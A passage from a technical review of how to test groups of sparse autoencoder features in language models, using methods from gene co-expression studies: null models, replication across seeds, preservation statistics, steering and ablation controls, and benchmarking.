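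The soft-frozen version is only partly random. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the limit of 0.8 keeps each direction very close to its starting point. But that limit still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, and training could freely adjust when the feature was active. The result is therefore better evidence that the tests are too easy than that learning makes no difference. The label test also used random passages as negatives, which favours broad labels. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

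Neither study grouped its features. It is still an open question whether groups from a randomised network would look as coherent as groups from a trained one.

### Comparing a cluster with other clusters

The study of 510 token clusters by Gordon and colleagues shows that the result of a comparison with random groups depends heavily on what "random" means. They counted a sparse autoencoder feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of the cluster's sampled contexts, and 259 clusters had a match. They then measured each matching feature on contexts from 20 other clusters chosen at random, and nearly all the features were active in fewer than 5% of these contexts. One feature was active in 90% of the contexts in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers, but in only 0.2% of the contexts from the other clusters.

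However, the "random clusters" are real clusters that the same method found. The comparison shows that a feature is specific to its cluster, but not how many arbitrary sets of tokens would also match a feature. A stricter test would be to collect sets of contexts that end in the same token and count how many of these sets match a feature. The share that match could be high, because many of the clusters consist mostly of one token and autoencoders have many single-token features.

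The method did less well against another control in the study. The clusters depend on how the model's parts respond to small changes in its weights. The researchers normally use the training loss to help choose those changes, but when they used random noise instead, they still found 288 clusters. The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence for the method. The clusters' contents are stronger evidence, because the normal method separated opening from closing quotation marks and the noise version did not.

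### A ladder of nulls for feature groups

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Correcting for the number of tests removes that kind of error, but it does not help when an effect is far above chance yet no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network. The paper recommends comparing results with nulls such as a fully randomised network, a network with one randomised block, or a partly trained one, each of which can be used to answer a different question.

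Four nulls, applied in order, are useful for testing feature groups. The second and third are inferred from the gene studies, and no published study of feature groups seems to have used all four.

| Null | What it keeps | What a group rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | The size of the group | Any features would have scored as well |
| Features matched for density and layer | Also each member's density and layer | The members score well because they are common or come from a particular layer |
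| Groups from shuffled activations | Each feature's frequency and the clustering procedure | The algorithm finds equally good groups in coincidences |
| Groups from an untrained model | The text, the architecture and the whole procedure | Patterns in the text are enough to produce the group |

The first null is easy to build, but a group can beat it easily. The second is a baseline for groups, much as ranking by node degree is a baseline for gene predictions. If the algorithm used co-activation to form the group, neither null is suitable for testing co-activation, because the algorithm has already searched for the most strongly connected features. Both nulls are better for testing scores that the algorithm did not use, such as how well a label fits.

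The third null applies the same clustering search to shuffled data. The researcher shuffles each feature's activations across tokens, separately from the other features, so every feature keeps its frequency but any link between features is accidental. To test labels, the researcher shows the naming model the real passages for the features in each shuffled-data group. Shuffling only within each domain, such as code or fiction, makes the null stricter because it preserves the composition effect.

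Some autoencoders allow only a fixed number of active features per token, and shuffling each feature separately breaks this rule. For data that record only whether a feature is active, one remedy is to find two tokens where feature A is active only on the first and feature B only on the second, then swap them so that B is active only on the first and A only on the second. Many such swaps scramble which features are active together but preserve how often each feature is active and how many features are active on each token.

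The fourth null takes the most compute because it requires a new autoencoder. It may also be the hardest to beat for groups named after topics. An untrained model can have separate features for "plaintiff", "court" and "statute". Because these words occur in the same documents, clustering by co-activation over whole documents could produce a group that fits the label "legal" even though the model has learned nothing about law. Groups whose members respond to many different words should be more likely to beat this null, given what Heap and colleagues found for single features.

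With any of these nulls, the researcher can calculate

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of null groups and r is the number that score at least as well as the real one. Twenty null groups are enough for a p-value below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. But if there are 300 groups to test, a single group can pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction on its own only with about 6,000 null groups. That is practical for the first two nulls. For an untrained model, it is more realistic to compare the whole set of real groups with the whole set from each of a few randomised networks.

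A group that fails only the fourth null may still be useful. For example, a "legal" group from an untrained model could help sort documents by subject. But the researcher can't present such a group as evidence of what the model learned.

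## Would the same groups appear again?

A module may appear only because of the particular tissue samples a biologist used. To check, biologists usually look for it in other data, such as samples from other people, another laboratory or another species. This is fairly easy with genes, because a gene keeps its identity from one data set to the next. But when a researcher retrains an autoencoder, it learns a new dictionary, in which many of the old features may have no counterpart.

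### Looking for a module in new data

The obvious test is to cluster the second data set too and count the genes that the old and new modules share. *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?* (Langfelder, Luo and colleagues, 2011) explains that a poor overlap doesn't prove a module is absent, because the clustering algorithm may have missed it with its current settings. In one example, a human brain module had 360 genes. When the algorithm was applied to chimpanzee brains, it scattered these genes over several modules and left 155 of them in none. Yet the pattern of correlations among the 360 genes was fairly similar in the two species, with a correlation of 0.56.

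Their alternative takes the list of genes from the first data set and measures two properties of these genes in the second, without clustering the second data set. Density preservation means that the genes are still strongly connected to one another. The simplest measure is their mean connection strength. Connectivity preservation means that the same pairs have the stronger connections and the same genes are the most central.

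A module can keep its connectivity while losing density. Suppose three genes have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one tissue and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in another. The mean correlation (density) is two-thirds lower in the second tissue, but the relative strengths of the correlations (connectivity) are the same.

Langfelder and colleagues found something similar with 24 genes that help to make cholesterol, using female mouse liver as the reference. The module's density and connectivity were both preserved in male liver. In fat tissue the connectivity was moderately preserved but the density hardly at all, and in muscle and brain there was no evidence that the module was preserved. Counting shared genes would have been useless, because the list came from GO and was the same in every tissue.

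### How to read the Z summary

A mean connection strength of 0.1 may be high in one network and ordinary in another. The researcher therefore shuffles the module labels among the genes of the second network many times and recalculates each measure. This gives

Z = (observed value − mean of shuffled values) / standard deviation of shuffled values

The Z summary is the average of two medians, one over four density measures and one over three connectivity measures. Langfelder and colleagues suggest that a value below 2 is no evidence of preservation, 2 to 10 is weak to moderate evidence, and above 10 is strong evidence. They chose these thresholds from simulations and call them rough guidelines. In *A Scalable Permutation Approach Reveals Replication and Preservation Patterns of Network Modules* (2016), Ritchie, Watts and colleagues also point out that significance tests for preserved modules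 have relied on heuristics.

The Z summary also depends strongly on module size. A module of 20 genes has 190 pairs, and one of 200 genes has 19,900. An average over more pairs varies less under shuffling, so the same observed value gives a higher Z. If the pairs were independent, Z would be about ten times as high for the larger module. They are not, so the difference is smaller, but a large module can still pass the threshold of 10 when a better-preserved small module fails.

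To compare modules of different sizes, Langfelder and colleagues rank them by the observed values instead. Of seven human brain modules, the large cortical one ranked sixth for preservation in chimpanzees. A smaller module, whose genes are most active in the caudate nucleus, an evolutionarily older region, ranked first. A rank shows only which modules are better preserved than others, so even the first might be poorly preserved.

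A high Z summary means that a module's genes are more closely connected in the new data, or connected in a pattern more like the original one, than random genes would be. Clustering the new data still might not find the module again, but preservation is enough for some purposes. *Meta-analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing co-expression in human neural organoids* uses it to check the quality of organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory. It compares 173 organoid data sets with real brain tissue and finds that they vary widely in how well they preserve the brain's co-expression.

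### Does co-expression replicate in single cells?

Crow, Paul and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting single-cell expression to characterize co-expression replicability*, built 163 networks, each from a single cell type, using data from 31 studies. They ranked the gene pairs in each network by correlation, averaged the ranks across networks, and tested how well the result predicted GO functions. Single networks had a mean AUC of 0.56, and the combined network had an AUC of 0.68. For bulk tissue, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.73. Averaging would not have helped if each network had contained only its own noise, so the networks must share some pattern, whether real or artificial.

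In a much larger study, *Identifying reproducible transcription regulator coexpression patterns with single cell transcriptomics*, Morin, Chu and Pavlidis (2025) examined which genes have reproducible partners. They used 120 human and 103 mouse data sets with more than 28 million cells. For each gene that regulates other genes, they listed the 200 genes most strongly co-expressed with it in each data set, then counted how many genes the lists from two data sets shared.

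| Human genes | Mean number of shared partners, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Randomly paired regulators | 2.7 |
| *E2F8*, the most consistent regulator | 40 |
| Ribosomal genes | 61 |

About two-thirds of the human regulators did better than all 1,000 random comparisons. This is strong evidence that their overlap is not accidental, but the overlap can still be small. The number of data sets needed also differs from gene to gene. On average, 18 data sets were enough to recover at least 80% of the partners that *E2F8* has in all the data combined. For *PAX6*, a regulator in the nervous system and the pancreas, the list of partners was still changing as the researchers added the last data sets.

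### A shared artefact replicates too

Replication rules out accidents of one data set, but not errors that all the data sets share. Crow and colleagues show this with their own data on 126 neurons, prepared in eight batches. For each batch, they built one network from the raw counts of RNA molecules and another after dividing each count by the cell's total. Dividing by the total is standard, but it can create correlations. If one very active gene doubles its output, the shares of all the other genes fall together, although their output has not changed.

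The raw-count and share versions both replicated well across batches. Averaged ranks spread more widely when networks agree than when they are unrelated, and the spread was 2.1 times the random level for raw counts and 1.8 times for shares. But the strongest 1% of links in the two versions had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.03, so at least one set must depend heavily on the processing. The researchers suspect it is the set from the share version, because its linked genes had fewer GO functions in common.

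Synapse genes show the same problem. Co-expression identified them with a mean AUC of 0.73 across the eight batches, but random sets of genes with matching expression levels scored 0.72, so the replicated result mostly reflected high expression. Morin and colleagues found a related artefact when they log-transformed their data. Even their random comparisons looked more reproducible, so they left that step out. The composition effect will also replicate wherever samples vary in their proportions of the same cell types.

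Agreement with a different kind of evidence is therefore more convincing than agreement with another similar data set. Morin and colleagues compared their lists with regulatory targets that other researchers had established in small, targeted experiments. For the median human regulator, the known targets ranked higher by co-expression than 95% of random sets of targets.

### Features that do not return

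Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether features reappear in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and read the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both were TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations on each token instead of using a sparsity penalty.

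Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one to one, maximizing total cosine similarity. They ran it once with the directions that features add to the model's activity and once with the directions that determine when features are active. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

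The threshold of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. In Pythia's 768-dimensional space, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. But directions counted as "shared" can still differ by up to about 45 degrees.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features with good labels could also fail to reappear. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10.

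The type of autoencoder matters too. Autoencoders trained with a penalty shared more features, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap between smaller dictionaries of that type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

### The same space, divided differently

A feature with no match in a second dictionary may still be represented there by a combination of other features. Suppose one dictionary describes part of a model's activity with four perpendicular directions. Another could cover the same four-dimensional space with four other perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 to every direction in the first. No feature would pass the 0.7 threshold, although both dictionaries cover the same information.

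In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. This is far higher than 42%, but the model and dictionary size were different, and the matching rule did not compare the directions that determine when a feature is active. One-to-one matching, which prevents several features from sharing a counterpart, gave nearly the same result.

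Most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none. The researchers call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. Unstable features had a lower mean density (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable features) and responded more often to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower density.

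The unstable features followed a pattern. Their directions effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs divide the same region of the model's activity in different ways.

### Does more data make features reproducible?

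In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activity with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule and threshold. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. The third column gives the share of features for which both runs of the matching chose the same partner, and the fourth gives the share that also passed the 0.7 threshold.

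| Type of autoencoder | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (trained with a penalty) | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

More data clearly helped, but having the same partner is weak evidence that two features mean the same thing. In one pair with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Ordinary quality scores also did not reveal the difference. With 5 million tokens, the autoencoders already reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference did, and their labels were often as accurate.

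These percentages may be higher than different seeds would give. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. Index numbers are arbitrary, so this would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started training from different random values. They probably started from the same values, which would make their features easier to match.

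More data alone may not make dictionaries match. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge if, among other conditions, only one dictionary is best, ignoring the order of its features. The example of the four directions shows how that condition can fail. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap, but it was still 42% after 8 billion tokens.

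### How a larger dictionary changes the members

Feature splitting changes which features there are to group, even if every concept survives. When one "San Francisco" feature becomes eleven, a clustering algorithm may put the eleven in a group of their own instead of with the features for other cities. One-to-one matching then exaggerates the difference between the dictionaries, because at most one of the eleven can match the original feature and the other ten count as new. When comparing dictionaries of different sizes, it is better to let several features match the same one.

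Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". We would expect both to be active on "lion", but the general feature may be inactive there. Training favours this because the direction of the "lion" feature can include whatever the general feature would have added, so only one feature needs to be active. The general feature then has exceptions that its label does not mention.

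Absorption can therefore cause any method that groups features by co-activation to miss a relationship. The two features are never active together on "lion", although one concept includes the other. Grouping by direction might still connect them, since the "lion" direction contains part of the general one. In another dictionary, the general feature may be active on "lion", and grouping by co-activation could then give a different group.

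More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference autoencoder. Absorption also does not clearly explain why features depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their autoencoders, though they warn that the usual measure suits a different part of the model.

### Are groups more stable than their members?

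The same groups could appear again even if many of their features do not, for the same reason that a subspace can persist when the directions within it change. But counting shared members would hardly show this. Suppose a group has 20 features and 42% of them, about 8, have a counterpart in a second dictionary. Even if the second dictionary has a group of 20 on the same theme that includes all 8 counterparts, the Jaccard similarity of the two groups is only 8/32, or 0.25. We should therefore expect a low overlap whether or not the theme survives.

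The evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues is encouraging but indirect. They compared the unstable features as a whole, not small groups with a common meaning. A subspace that fills about 60% of the dimensions is also easy to reproduce, because two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%. The classifier is better evidence, because it shows that the same kinds of direction are unstable in each run. But we can't tell from either result whether a group of 20 "legal" features would appear again.

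Groups could also be less stable than their members, because clustering adds further choices. A group's stability may depend on what it contains. Unstable features often respond to fragments of words, so groups about spelling should lose more members than groups about topics. This is an inference from single features, but a researcher could test it by comparing the two kinds of group across a few seeds.

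### Measuring preservation without identifiers

If the dictionary stays the same, the gene methods apply almost unchanged. A researcher forms groups on half the documents and calculates density and connectivity preservation on the other half, using phi as the correlation. The shuffled comparison should use features matched for activation density. This tests whether the groups depend on the choice of documents. Testing whether they depend on the mix of text requires a second half with a different mix.

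Matching cell clusters is a better model for comparisons across dictionaries. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compared two atlases that had no cells in common, each with more than 5,000 clusters. Matching the clusters by the activity of genes measured in both atlases gave 2,009 pairs in which each cluster was the other's best match. Clusters were much harder to tell from their close neighbours than from most others.

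Groups of features from the two autoencoders can be compared using shared text, just as the cells were compared using shared genes. The researcher runs both autoencoders on the same tokens, puts the activations of each group's members on a common scale, and averages them at each token to get a profile for the group. Two groups match if each has its highest correlation with the other. Random groups with similar densities show how high a correlation to expect by chance. Calculating the correlations within domains as well guards against the composition effect.

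*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, already does part of this for single features. It reports how similar the matched directions are, how similar they would be in two random dictionaries, and how well the features' activations correlate. The method in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* could help when two features respond to similar passages but not to the same tokens, because it does not need the tokens to coincide. It was designed to match features across layers, so it would need to be tested separately across seeds.

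The other option is to compare the subspaces that two groups span. If each group spans k dimensions, their overlap is

S = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where the θ are the principal angles, which measure how far one subspace is tilted away from the other. S is 1 if the subspaces are identical and on average k/d for random ones in a space of d dimensions. For 20 dimensions out of 768, that is about 0.03. In the example of the four directions S is 1, although no single feature has a match. The calculation makes sense only for dictionaries from the same layer, and it ignores when the features are active.

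Neither method shows that two matched groups do the same thing in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating either of two matched single features has the same effect on the output of DINOv2, an image model. It recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test as well as how many have similar directions. The share that passed was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6, so a result from one layer may not hold in another.

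## Can interventions settle what correlations cannot?

A biologist can study what a gene does by silencing it and seeing what changes in the cell. If two genes are co-expressed only because both are active in neurons, silencing one may have quite different effects from silencing the other. Silencing either should do similar damage if both help to build the same protein complex. Researchers can do the same with neural network features by ablating or steering them. These interventions usually give better evidence about function than correlations do, but they can mislead in their own ways, several of which are common to both fields.

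### Grouping genes by the effects of silencing them

Knocking out genes one by one is slow. A Perturb-seq experiment tests hundreds or thousands of genes together in a large pool of cells. Researchers silence one gene per cell, then sequence each cell's RNA separately to identify the silenced gene and measure how active the other genes were.

The result is a table with a row for each silenced gene and a column for each measured gene. Grouping the columns puts together genes that respond alike. This is still co-expression, but across silenced genes instead of tissue samples. *Proteome effects of genome-wide single gene perturbations* similarly sorts 1,171 proteins into 113 groups by their levels across knockout strains. Grouping the rows puts together genes whose loss has similar effects, which is the better guide to what a gene does.

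In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) silenced all 9,866 genes expressed in the human leukaemia cells they studied. They then took 1,973 genes whose silencing had a strong effect and correlated the effects of every pair. They checked the results against 327 protein complexes from CORUM, a curated catalogue. Pairs of genes from the same complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs.

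That median mostly describes large complexes, because a complex of 80 proteins contributes 3,160 pairs and a complex of five contributes ten. This imbalance can affect how successful a screen appears. *A method for benchmarking genetic screens reveals a predominant mitochondrial bias* examined screens that measure how knocking out genes affects cancer cell growth, and found that mitochondrial complexes accounted for much of the screens' apparent success.

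The predictions that Replogle and colleagues tested are more convincing. They chose ten poorly studied genes whose silencing resembled the loss of known ribosome genes. Silencing nine of the ten impaired ribosome production, each time damaging the half of the ribosome they had predicted. The screen also separated a known protein complex, Integrator, into parts whose silencing had different effects. An uncharacterised gene, *C7orf26*, grouped with three of Integrator's 14 core subunits, and the researchers then showed in the laboratory that the four proteins form a stable complex.

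*A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* found a similar pattern in stem cells. Membership of the same complex was the best predictor of similar effects, apart from closeness on the chromosome, which often means the tool accidentally silenced a neighbouring gene. Other functional annotations did not improve the prediction. Such groups are therefore good evidence for a shared complex, but weaker evidence for a broad label such as "metabolism".

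Groups based on interventions can also reflect how the experiment works. *A network of human functional gene interactions from knockout fitness screens* grouped genes by which cancer cells needed them to grow, and labelled 30 groups, containing 270 genes, as artefacts. Some cancer cells carry many extra copies of a stretch of DNA. Cutting all the copies harms the cell whatever the genes there do, so neighbouring genes appear to share a function. This resembles the composition effect, but the cause is the number of DNA copies rather than the mix of cell types.

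The groups also depend on the cell and on what the researcher measures. When Replogle and colleagues sampled the leukaemia cells on two different days, the effects of silencing the same gene had a median correlation of 0.50. The median was 0.23 between leukaemia cells and retinal cells. *Perturb-Multimodal* describes a screen in intact tissue that recorded both RNA and microscope images. The relationships between genes in the RNA data had a correlation of 0.42 with those in the image data.

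Perturbation screens also produce groups without labels. *The diverse functions of viral microproteins* explicitly uses guilt by association to interpret its Perturb-seq groups. These associations are better than those from co-expression, but the final inference is the same.

### Steering a model with co-activation groups

Deng and colleagues built groups from co-activation and then tested them by intervention. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts, such as three completed sentences about capitals followed by "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they kept any feature that was among the five most active on at least one token. They then applied the correlation threshold of 0.9 and the density cutoff of 1% described earlier, which left separate groups of connected features. When they ablated these groups one at a time, usually only two or three had a large effect on the model's predictions.

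The links alone are weak evidence of what features mean, because features that are active only on the same token correlate perfectly. For example, if two features are active only on "China", one might represent the country and the other any short name after "of".

The automatic labels could not establish what a group represents either. None of the labels in the groups for Spain mentioned Spain. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland, and some groups for translation languages had labels about programming. Either the labels were wrong or the features did not belong, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the interventions.

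To steer the model from China to Nigeria, the researchers ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, raising each feature by a proportion of the highest activation they had seen. They counted the steering as successful if the model gave the correct answer for Nigeria. They could also change the relation, for example from capital to language, or change the country and the relation at once.

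| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are good evidence that a group does more than promote words associated with its country. When asked for the language of China with the Nigeria group amplified, the model answered "English", followed by Yoruba and other Nigerian languages. A group that only promoted Nigerian words would be unlikely to put "English" first.

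The 23% average for verbs comes entirely from two simpler relations, capitalising the verb (31%) and giving its first letter (81%). Steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model may handle relations such as past tense mainly in its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens.

When the researchers amplified the group for "sink" and asked for the past tense of "break", the model answered "sought". For "hide", it answered "slid". These failures suggest that the group may represent words that begin with "s", which no measure of co-activation on the original prompt would have revealed.

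The researchers also made many choices during the procedure. For countries, they picked the groups whose ablation changed the predictions most sensibly. That approach failed for the other tasks, so they merged several influential groups instead. For verbs, they used the version that steered best, so the low success rates are harder to dismiss. However, they did test steering on prompts in a different format, which guards against groups that work only with the original wording.

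Using more text would make the links between features more meaningful. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin) builds co-activation networks from a million tokens. With that much text, two unrelated features are much less likely to be active on exactly the same tokens.

### Supernodes made by hand

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the method behind the supernodes that Lindsey and colleagues made by hand. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate the computation of a model's neurons instead of reconstructing its activity. Diagrams called attribution graphs show how the transcoders' features influence one another and the output.

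A graph can contain hundreds of features even after the researchers remove the less influential ones, so they merged some into "supernodes". For example, a small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged these because only the initial D mattered on this prompt. They also tried clustering features by direction and by the links in the graph, but no automated method produced every grouping they needed. They did not measure how coherent the supernodes were and left that judgment to readers.

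To test a graph, researchers set every feature in a supernode to the opposite of its normal value and checked whether later supernodes and the output changed as the graph predicted. One test used 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

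Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests have limits. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept the model's attention fixed during the intervention, so a direct link in the graph was nearly certain to pass the test. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, then when intervening on A, a change in C is much stronger evidence for the graph than a change in B.

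The size of a supernode also affects the result of an intervention. In the acronym example, the supernode for saying a word with A in second place contained one feature, while the one for D in first place contained six. Reversing the single feature had only a minor effect on the output, and the researchers saw a clear effect only at five times the strength. Ranking groups by their effect at one fixed strength would therefore favour large groups.

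### Automating the supernodes

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* groups features by their labels, which costs only a few cents for a small graph. It compares the automated groups with human ones from 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the group's member from ten feature labels. It succeeded for 67% of human groups, 81% of automated groups of similar size and 22% of random groups. This test favours the automated groups because they were formed using the labels. In another test, the model had to pick out passages that activated the group. Human and automated groups both scored 82%, and random groups scored 55%.

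*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B without using labels. It described each neuron by which input tokens activated it and which output tokens it promoted, and grouped neurons together only if they were similar in both respects. A language model then named the groups.

They applied the method to a prompt that sometimes led the model to give harmful advice about pills. Across more than 150 variants of the prompt, they correlated each group's estimated contribution with how often the model gave harmful answers. They then suppressed or doubled each group on the original prompt and sampled 50 answers each time. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

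| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful when suppressed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations predicted. The label and correlation of "medication safety deflection" both suggest that suppressing the group would make harmful answers more common, but suppressing it eliminated them. The correlation for "urgent medication reminders" was misleading in the same way. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because one covers many prompts and the other only one. Still, someone who relied on labels or correlations to choose which group to suppress could have made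 a serious mistake.

Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran the best-controlled test in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They recorded how each feature in a graph responded to a handful of related prompts, and grouped features that responded to the same concept in the same way. To test the groups, they tried to make Gemma 2 2B give the capital of a different US state, for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states.

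Their groups produced the new capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random sets with the same number of features from each layer. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their meaning, worked for 4.2%. The groups were less successful on other topics, with 18.9% for questions about painters, where random sets reached 1.1%. Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with ones made by a human, which existed only for the Dallas prompt. Steering 49 other states towards Austin worked for 40 with the automated groups and 38 with the human ones. The human groups contained only 21 features, compared with 458 in the automated ones.

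### How an intervention can mislead

In three of Birardi and Paulo's four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. If ablating a "Texas" group makes "Austin" less likely, that is weak evidence for the label, because ablating many other features would do the same. Replacing "Austin" with the capital of a chosen state is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to do by accident.

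Strong interventions make this problem worse. Birardi and Paulo's successes were concentrated at two moderate strengths, and higher strengths sometimes overshot and disrupted the text. In the pills experiment, suppressing "pills safety redirect" also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Likewise, silencing two unrelated essential genes may produce similar profiles because losing either one makes the cell sick, and a clustering algorithm could then group them.

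A group may have a role even if ablating it has no effect. Silencing had a detectable effect on expression for only 31% of the genes that Replogle and colleagues targeted. Some of the others may do nothing in those cells, and some were only weakly silenced, but another gene can also take over from a silenced one. Models may have backups too. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons behind answers such as "Austin" into 64 groups. Ablating most of these groups one at a time had little effect, although every neuron had been selected for its estimated contribution. Ameisen and colleagues warn that inactive features may become active and compensate for ablated ones.

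To look for a backup, geneticists silence two genes together. The same calculation works for features. If E(A) is the effect of ablating group A, the interaction of groups A and B is

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%. Ablating A lowers this to 88%, ablating B lowers it to 87%, and ablating both lowers it to 30%. The separate effects add up to 5 percentage points and the joint effect is 60, so I = 55. Each group compensated for the loss of the other, so testing them separately would have missed both.

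Selecting groups by their results creates a further error. Suppose a researcher ablates 50 groups on one prompt, and each group's effect averages zero across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of the 50 effects will typically be about 4.5 points. If the researcher picks that group and reports 4.5 points as its effect, the finding is circular, and the group's expected effect on new prompts is zero. Choosing the layers, the intervention strength or the combination of groups by their results inflates the reported effect in the same way.

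### Controls for an intervention on a group

The random groups need more care here than for testing labels. Most features are at zero on any given prompt, so ablating a random set from the whole dictionary changes almost nothing, and any real group will beat it. The random features should be active on the prompt and come from the same layers. Ablating a group in one layer removes the vector

**Δ** = f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

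from the model's activity, where the sum runs over the group's features in that layer. Choosing random sets with a similar length of **Δ** ensures that both interventions disturb the model by about the same amount. If the researcher tries seven combinations and several strengths for the real group, every random group should get the same number of attempts.

Testing the model on unrelated tasks shows whether an intervention is specific, and interventions on Deng and colleagues' verb groups were not. It also makes sense to test closely related topics, such as Japan after ablating the China group, and to check that the model still writes coherent text. If ablating the China group damages every answer about Asia, the group has a broader role than its label suggests.

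Researchers can address the circularity by selecting the group and the intervention strength on one set of prompts, then reporting the effect on another. The second set should at least use new wording, but a better test uses a relation that played no part in forming the group. Deng and colleagues defined each country group as the features shared by prompts about its capital, currency and language. If intervening on the Nigeria group also made the model name the right continent, that would be stronger evidence that the group represents the country and not just those three facts.

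Even with these controls, a group's effect may come from a few of its members. To check this, the researcher can randomly split the group in half, steer with each half at a strength that gives a similar length of **Δ**, and repeat with other splits. If most halves push the model towards the same answer, the members probably share a role. If only the halves containing one particular feature do so, the label describes that feature and not the group.

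## How should grouping and labelling methods be benchmarked?

Researchers who propose a way of grouping features usually test it on their own data with their own measure, so it is hard to tell which method is better. A benchmark tests every method on the same data with the same measure. Biologists have built several benchmarks for gene modules and gene functions, and these exposed weaknesses that ordinary evaluations had missed, including some in the benchmarks themselves.

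### Anonymous networks and disease genes

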